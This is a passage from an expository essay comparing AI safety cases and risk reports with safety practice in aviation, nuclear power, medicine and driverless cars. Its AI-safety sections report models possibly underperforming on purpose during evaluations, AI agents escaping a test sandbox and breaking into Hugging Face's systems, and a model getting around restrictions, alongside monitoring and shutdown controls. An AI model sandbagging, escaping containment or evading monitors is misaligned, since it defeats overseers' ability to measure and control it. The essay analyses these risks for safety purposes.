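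3. Practice exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
4. The model scores below the level of an apprentice.
5. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The first claim is true by definition, but it relies on monitoring after release to catch every unfamiliar danger. Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it. For the third claim, researchers can measure how well people of different skill levels do on the exercises, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Evaluators under pressure to approve a release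 might also choose exercises that the model does badly on.

The fifth claim is probably the weakest, because it concerns what other people could do with the model. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving the model's instructions and tools, and to train it on successful examples, until further effort brings little gain. Suppose an apprentice solves 40 per cent of the exercises and the evaluators' best version of the model solves 25 per cent. If someone publishes better tools a month later and the model's score rises to 45 per cent, the safety case fails even though the model has not changed. A government with a private collection of software flaws might also train the model better than the evaluators could. The model might also underperform on purpose, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of the time. Training on successful examples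 should make this harder to sustain, but it can fail to bring out an ability that the model has.

Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical limit on total risk, because doing so would imply "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". They suggest that developers could eventually attach a probability to each claim. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is not the chance of a disaster, since a claim can be false without anyone being harmed, but 77 per cent is far below the confidence people expect of an airliner.

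The argument that a model is unable to cause harm also stops working once the model becomes skilled enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue either that safeguards will stop it from causing harm, or that it will reliably avoid causing harm even when it could. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood argument, but developers can no longer use it when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a strong safety case.

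### When a barrier failed

Much of the argument from safeguards depends on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

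A fault tree would list the sandbox as a barrier with some probability of failure. But engineers cannot estimate that probability from ordinary use, because a capable agent may look for gaps that ordinary programs never reach. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is a much better test, although the results may not apply to a more capable model.

OpenAI has also added more monitoring, in which classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to alert staff to a concern within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. An agent that acts every five seconds could take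 720 actions in that hour.

OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the engineers built the system knowing what had happened, so the replay shows that they have dealt with one known failure. The September escape was a fairer test. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

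One of the new safeguards, a control built by OpenAI, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command and works independently of the research program using the model. It is simple enough to test like a reactor's shutdown system. If engineers triggered it 3,000 times under realistic conditions and it always worked, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They have no comparable way to measure how often the monitors will miss a reason to use it.

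### Safety cases and risk reports in practice

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Before a training run, its leaders would write a structured argument that the run is safe. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Other recommendations include keeping unalterable records of agents' actions and asking staff to imagine how the run might go wrong.

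OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. thezvi thinks the guidelines are far better than existing practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries especially about relying on a list of known dangers. Most of the guidelines are also process assurance. For example, a veto is valuable if its holder can recognise a dangerous run, but having one is not evidence that a run is safe.

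Anthropic has published similar arguments as risk reports. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, it wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible", and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025, used words instead of a number, describing the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. This is weaker support than agreement on a number would be, because one group may use "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and another to mean one in a million.

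### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company followed its own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can assess a company against such a standard without estimating probabilities. Goemans and colleagues treat this kind of audit as indirect evidence that evaluators did their work properly.

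Checking the safety claim itself takes more access and skill. In the hacking example, an outside team could spend a month trying to improve the model's score of 25 per cent. If the team reached 45 per cent, it would refute the fifth claim, even if the company's paperwork was in order. If it couldn't reach 45, the claim would be stronger but still not proven. Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates, because companies have an incentive to make theirs low.

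Companies have started to ask for common rules. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. A shared standard would make companies easier to compare, but if the companies write it themselves, they will decide how much evidence is enough.

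### Engineering or paperwork?

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and revise it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and record why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. Frontier developers instead usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing bad enough to prevent release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence.

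The critique also challenges the usual justification for safety cases, which is partly that they have worked in nuclear power and aviation. If developers leave out the practices that made them work there, that record does not support the new version. The result may be what safety engineers call paper safety, in which people write a document to approve a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar doubts and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

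Supporters reply that developers already make these arguments without writing them down. A company that releases a model after it fails a hacking test is assuming that the test resembles real attacks and that nobody will get the model to perform better than it did in the test. Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their template may be false, but writing the claims down lets critics say which ones they doubt. The template's list of defeaters supports this reply, since it includes many of the best objections to the template.

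OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the York critique because they apply during training, when developers can still change the model. But they cover only one stage. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's November policy goes further by including a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

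A related dispute concerns learning from failures. OpenAI took the failures of its long-running model as support for iterative deployment, in which developers release a system gradually and correct problems as they appear. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for taking the model offline but argued that repeatedly fixing individual symptoms is dangerous if the model still tends to get around its restrictions. Littlewood's advice to treat a program as new after every fix supports this concern, since a fix can remove the observed failure without removing its cause.

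A safety case is more than paperwork if it can stop a project. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that safety tests can do this. No one had to calculate a probability, because the model was measurably worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. The 11-day halt in September is stronger evidence, because OpenAI says that stopping work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage.

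## Which earlier technologies is machine learning like, and where do the comparisons fail?

Machine learning researchers have compared their field with alchemy, the steam engine and civil engineering. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said machine learning had become alchemy when he accepted an award in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked in practice but nobody understood well, according to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018). In one of his examples, a team's error rate rose from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent because somebody had changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi was happy with this approach for photo-sharing services, but not for health care systems.

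Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although it often did. He wrote that criticising the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines.

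LeCun's examples are good evidence about invention but not about safety. Engineers raised steam pressures before they understood boilers, and many people died. The Wright brothers had no complete theory of flight, but in 1901 they tested about 200 model wings in a homemade wind tunnel. Their tests were close to what Rahimi wanted in *Response to Yann LeCun*, which was simple experiments and simple theorems about the small parts from which researchers build their models. He agreed that alchemical methods speed up progress and said he was not asking for mathematics for its own sake.

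LeCun has since insisted that deep learning is engineering science, as VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the engineering discipline that such systems need does not exist yet. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots around the baby's heart and put the risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the study behind this figure was ten years old and had used a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the newer machine was picking up noise. The scanner worked and the geneticist followed the research, but nobody had checked whether the old statistics applied to the new images.

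Jordan compared this with the bridges that people built before civil engineering existed, some of which fell down. The comparison explains why good components are not enough, but people, unlike steel, change their behaviour in response to being measured. If a bank's model starts to reject applicants who mention debts, some applicants will stop mentioning them, and the model's training data will no longer describe the bank's customers.

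### Seven conditions

Older industries ask for similar properties in a safe product. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists consistent behaviour in normal use, robustness in abnormal conditions, predictable failures and limits on harm. Seven conditions made it easier for engineers to provide these properties. This table compares the technologies as they are now, not as they were when boiler explosions were common.

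| Condition | Airliners | Bridges | Boilers | Reactors | Medicines | Narrow learned components | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested theory of failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Stable design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Restricted environment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent failures | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
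| Failures seen and investigated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| No adversary | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Someone liable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Engineers know how steel cracks and how reactor fuel melts. Pharmacologists can screen a medicine for some known dangers, such as liver damage, but cannot predict every reaction to it. With a narrow learned component, engineers know that fog or unfamiliar objects will increase the error rate, but not which image will cause an error. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which about 40 per cent of the automotive industry's software safety methods did not apply to learned models. No theory predicts which tasks a general-purpose model will get wrong.

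A stable design keeps past experience relevant, which is how Downer explains the safety of airliners. American utilities ordered reactors of many different designs, so the lessons from one plant applied only partly to the next. Machine learning developers can keep a component with a narrow task unchanged, though they often retrain it, and they replace general-purpose models within months.

Bridges and reactors have to withstand whatever happens around them. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977, when container ships were much smaller than they are now, and collapsed in 2024 after a container ship hit it. Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, but by one estimate doctors write about a fifth of American prescriptions for other uses. The environment is well defined for a component that reads airport signs, but not for one that monitors city streets. Developers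 of general-purpose models mostly don't try to list the situations in which people will use the models.

Failures in airliners and reactors can have common causes, such as volcanic ash or a flooded site, but one patient's allergic reaction does not make the next patient's more likely. Every copy of a learned component has the same faults, but the copies encounter different scenes, and a different kind of sensor can catch some of their mistakes. General-purpose models get the table's worst grade because even different companies' models share errors, and one faulty update can reach millions of users on the same day.

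People notice when a bridge falls down, but they may not connect a heart attack with a medicine or learn that a scan missed a tumour. Investigators examine dramatic incidents involving general-purpose models, but nobody counts most of the models' wrong answers.

Some people want to attack airliners and reactors, but guards and security checks keep most of them away. Antibiotics face an unusual kind of adversary, bacteria that evolve resistance. Vandals can confuse a car's camera with stickers, but they gain little by it. Attackers can gain much more from a general-purpose model, and they can practise on it for little money.

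Cryptography offers some hope, because it became rigorous despite facing determined attackers. According to Windows on Theory, it too resembled alchemy before the work of Claude Shannon in the 1940s and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in the 1970s. But cryptographers can define success exactly, for instance by requiring that nobody without the key can tell which of two messages an encrypted text contains. Machine learning developers have no comparable definition of a harmless answer.

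American law caps what reactor owners must pay after an accident. An expert quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* says lawsuits over medical AI currently fall on doctors, not developers, and it is even less clear who is liable when a patient takes bad advice from a chatbot. This weakens the incentive that once led boiler insurers to send out inspectors, because the company best placed to fix a fault may not have to pay for the damage.

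Adding up the entries would be misleading, since strength in one condition can compensate for weakness in another. Medicines are the best example, because patients trust them even when nobody fully understands how they work.

### Medicines: approval without a full explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Since 1962, the United States has required makers of new medicines to prove that the medicines work, but not to explain how. Makers prove this with randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the medicine or a placebo. This makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If their results then differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, the medicine is the likely cause.

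Suppose 1,500 people take a new heart medicine and 1,500 take a placebo. Over the trial, 135 people (9 per cent) in the first group and 180 (12 per cent) in the second have heart attacks. The medicine seems to prevent 3 heart attacks per 100 patients, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error puts the true benefit between about 0.8 and 5.2. The trial would also reveal common harms. If the medicine gives one patient in 50 a serious rash, about 30 people in the first group will get it.

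It would probably miss a rare harm. Suppose the medicine destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 people in the trial took it, the chance of seeing no case would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

If half the people in the trial take the placebo, the chance that it sees no cases rises to 86 per cent. Even if one case occurred, researchers could not easily tell it from coincidence. They would need about 30,000 people on the medicine for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. But if a million people take it after approval, about 100 will lose their livers.

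Something similar happened with AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. It caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one person in 100,000. The first large trial results covered about 12,000 vaccinated people, so they had only an 11 per cent chance of including a case. Doctors recognised the problem in March 2021, after millions of vaccinations, because the clots came with an unusually low platelet count. Harms that look ordinary can go unnoticed for longer. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which many older people have anyway. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial of about 2,600 people found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking Vioxx and 26 among those taking a placebo.

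Hospitals could test a learned model in the same way without understanding its parameters, for example by giving it to 20 randomly chosen clinics and comparing their patients' outcomes with those at 20 others. Regulators seldom require this. The FDA authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, mostly through routes that need no new clinical trials, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

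Developers would learn less from trials of general-purpose models than drug companies learn from trials of medicines. A medicine's molecule stays the same after the trial, but a new version of a model may behave differently. A medicine also has a specific use, whereas a general-purpose model has many, and a trial of a chatbot's advice on diabetes is poor evidence about its advice on chest pain.

The largest difference is the size of the rare harms. A bad reaction to a medicine usually injures one patient, who also had the chance to benefit. Most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Suppose an agent saves its users $20 per task, but one task in a million causes $100 million in damage. The damage averages $100 per task, so the agent does more harm than good. A trial of 3,000 tasks would measure the $20 accurately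 but have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing the damage. A developer could still rely on such a trial if something outside the model, such as a spending limit, kept any single failure small.

### What a list of marvels leaves out

The National Academies took the examples of aeroplanes, cars and nuclear technology from a list of the 20 greatest engineering achievements of the 20th century. Carchidi relies on the same examples. But a list of successes cannot show what caused them, because it leaves out the technologies that failed.

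Successful technologies alone can't show whether strict safety standards lead to success. Suppose engineers develop 100 technologies, of which 10 become great achievements, and 8 of those 10 had strict standards. If 72 of the 90 failures also had strict standards, then the success rate was one in ten with or without them, so the standards made no difference. Nobody has made the full count of successes and failures, and it would be difficult because people forget most failed technologies.

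The British airship R101 received its certificate of airworthiness just before it left for India in October 1930. It crashed in France that night, killing 48 people, and Britain gave up building airships. The certificate did not make the R101 safe, and better paperwork might not have either, because the design depended on huge bags of hydrogen.

The list of achievements also includes the internet, whose basic protocol does not guarantee that any message will arrive. Other software detects missing pieces and requests them again. The internet is therefore evidence that engineers can build dependable systems from undependable parts, but not that great technologies begin with guarantees. Airliners and reactors do show that technologies can succeed under strict standards, but there are better reasons to want such standards than a list of successes, such as the number of people who died in boiler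 accidents before boilers had them.

### Three standards for one fleet

Even if everyone agreed on how dangerous a system is, they might disagree about whether to allow it. Regulators use at least three standards:

- An absolute bound sets a maximum failure rate that applies whatever the alternatives are.
- Under British safety law, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Since a court case about a coal mine in 1949, this has meant that employers must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
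- A comparative standard requires the new system to be no worse than the people or the equipment it replaces.

Suppose the people of a large city drive a billion miles a year and 12 of them die in crashes, which is about the American average. A company offers to replace all the drivers with 20,000 driverless cars, which would reduce deaths to 6 a year. At an average of 25 mph, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, which is above the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷. An extra sensor would prevent one more death a year and cost $500 per car per year, or $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the sensor is worth its cost. Assume no other improvement is affordable.

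| Standard | Without the sensor, 6 deaths a year | With the sensor, 5 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour | Reject | Reject |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reject | Accept |
| No worse than human drivers | Accept | Accept |

The comparative standard is not always the most lenient. Suppose a better fleet would have 3 deaths a year but would replace a tram network that carried the same passengers with one death a year. The fleet would meet the absolute bound, at 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, but fail the comparative standard, because it would have three times as many deaths as the trams.

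The National Academies warn that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation, and in this example it would also lead to more deaths. If the city refuses the cars until they meet the absolute bound, and this takes five years, 60 people will die in that time with human drivers, instead of 25 with the fleet. The improved cars would then cut deaths from 5 a year to 4, so making up for the 35 extra deaths would take 35 years, even if the original cars never improved. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND reached a similar conclusion about American roads in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, introducing driverless cars when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

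This calculation assumes that the city knows the fleet's death rate in advance. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the fleet would have 5 deaths a year and a 40 per cent chance that it would have 30. The average is 15, which is worse than human drivers, so the city should not replace them all at once. But it could let the fleet handle a tenth of the traffic, which would limit the harm if the fleet is dangerous, and count serious injuries. These are far more common than deaths, so they would soon indicate which estimate was right. If it was the lower one, the city could expand the fleet sooner than if it had kept it off the roads.

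Who dies can also change even when total deaths fall. If the fleet saves nine drunk drivers but kills two cyclists who would otherwise have lived, the lower total will not reassure the cyclists' families. The comparative standard also needs a baseline. It works for a model that reads scans, because radiologists already read them. It helps little with the risk that a general-purpose model will assist in a new kind of attack, because that risk does not replace an older one. An absolute bound makes more sense there, although it is much harder to show that a developer has met it.

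### Is adoption already slow where mistakes are dangerous?

New standards would matter less if hospitals and other cautious organisations already refused to use unproven models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they largely do in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow adoption of newer methods mainly to safety, because developers of more complex models can't anticipate all the conditions in which people will use them.

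Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool sold by the hospital software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors had recognised the illness. They add that regulators such as the FDA enforce caution, and expect adoption to remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

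The sepsis tool doesn't fit this view well, because hundreds of American hospitals were using it before outside researchers published its failures in 2021. A second version is better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. But only 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct in a study published in 2026, according to *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, so doctors still faced roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. Hospitals adopted the tool quickly and then found it hard to use, which is a different problem from slow adoption.

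Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes AI moving into higher-stakes medical decisions, often faster than anyone can interpret the evidence. Doctors consult OpenEvidence without going through their hospitals' IT departments, and the FDA has signalled looser oversight of some software that supports clinical decisions. The share of American doctors who use AI rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 81 per cent in 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey reported in the newsletter Dose of AI's *81% of Doctors Now Use AI*. That figure is weak evidence of dangerous use, because it includes doctors who use AI only to write up notes.

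Some doctors do resist AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish doctors descriptions of patients who might have urinary infections, followed by a test result. They told some doctors that the result came from an AI model and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. The doctors who thought it came from AI changed their minds 41 per cent less, and about a third largely ignored it. Both results were equally accurate, so this slow adoption was not a response to measured danger.

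Adoption can also be slow where little is at stake, so safety can't be the only cause. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, in The Indian Express, reports that the share of American employees who said their workplace had adopted AI stayed at about 38 per cent in late 2025, and that Sam Altman called the technology's spread "surprisingly slow". Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades when he spoke to Yascha Mounk in 2026, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He pointed out that AI now writes most code, but people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of the two researchers, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields.

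The evidence fits a narrower version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Adoption is slow where a regulator must approve a system before anyone uses it, as with learned components in aircraft, but it can be fast where a doctor can open a website and ask a question, even about a dangerous illness. The caution they describe therefore depends partly on rules that governments can relax, and the FDA has started to relax some of them.
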